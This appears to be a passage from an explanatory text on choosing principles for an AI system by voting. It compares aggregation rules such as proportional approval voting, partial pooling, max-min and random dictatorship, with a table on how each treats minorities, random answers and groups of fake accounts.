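Proportional approval voting gives a fake group influence only in proportion to its size. In the example with five principles, ten fake accounts that approve of their own principle would not get it onto the list, but 21 would. A real group of ten would also fail to get its principle onto the list. Any rule that gives a small group more than proportional influence does the same for an invalid group that the developer mistakes for a real one.

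A developer can reduce this risk without ignoring small groups by using partial pooling, described in the previous section. With k at 10, two fake accounts that rate A at 1 and B at 0 would have an estimated rating of 0.75 for B. The low-income students' estimated rating for A would be 0.27, so max-min would still pick B. An attacker would need 19 accounts instead of one. But a sincere group of two people would get equally little protection, unless the developer had other evidence that its members were real and had read the question.

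| Rule | Treatment of minorities | Effect of random answers | Effect of a fake group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Loses whenever outnumbered | Small unless the vote is close | Small until it outweighs the majority's lead |
| Average rating | Strong feelings count, if scales are comparable | Pulls ratings together | Grows with its size and with extreme ratings |
| Pooled fit (Borda) | Depends on which other replies are in the data | Shrinks score gaps | Grows with its size; near-duplicate replies can also change the winner |
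| Similarity-weighted fit | As above, but duplicates have little effect | Shrinks score gaps | Grows with its size |
| Copeland rule with Pareto optimality | Protected only where everyone agrees | Breaks unanimity | One account can break unanimity |
| Max-min | Protects the worst-off group, whatever its size | Makes a group seem to care less | Can decide the result at any size |
| Limits on harm | Protected from losses above the limit | Blurs the estimated losses | Can block options by claiming large losses |
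| Group-aware consensus | Can block statements but not pass its own | Severe if random responders form a group | Can block every statement |
| Proportional approval voting | Gets its share of a list, if large enough | Small unless a group is near the threshold | Gets a place only if large enough |
| Random dictatorship | Gets its way in proportion to its size | Pulls the odds towards an even split | Gets its way in proportion to its size |
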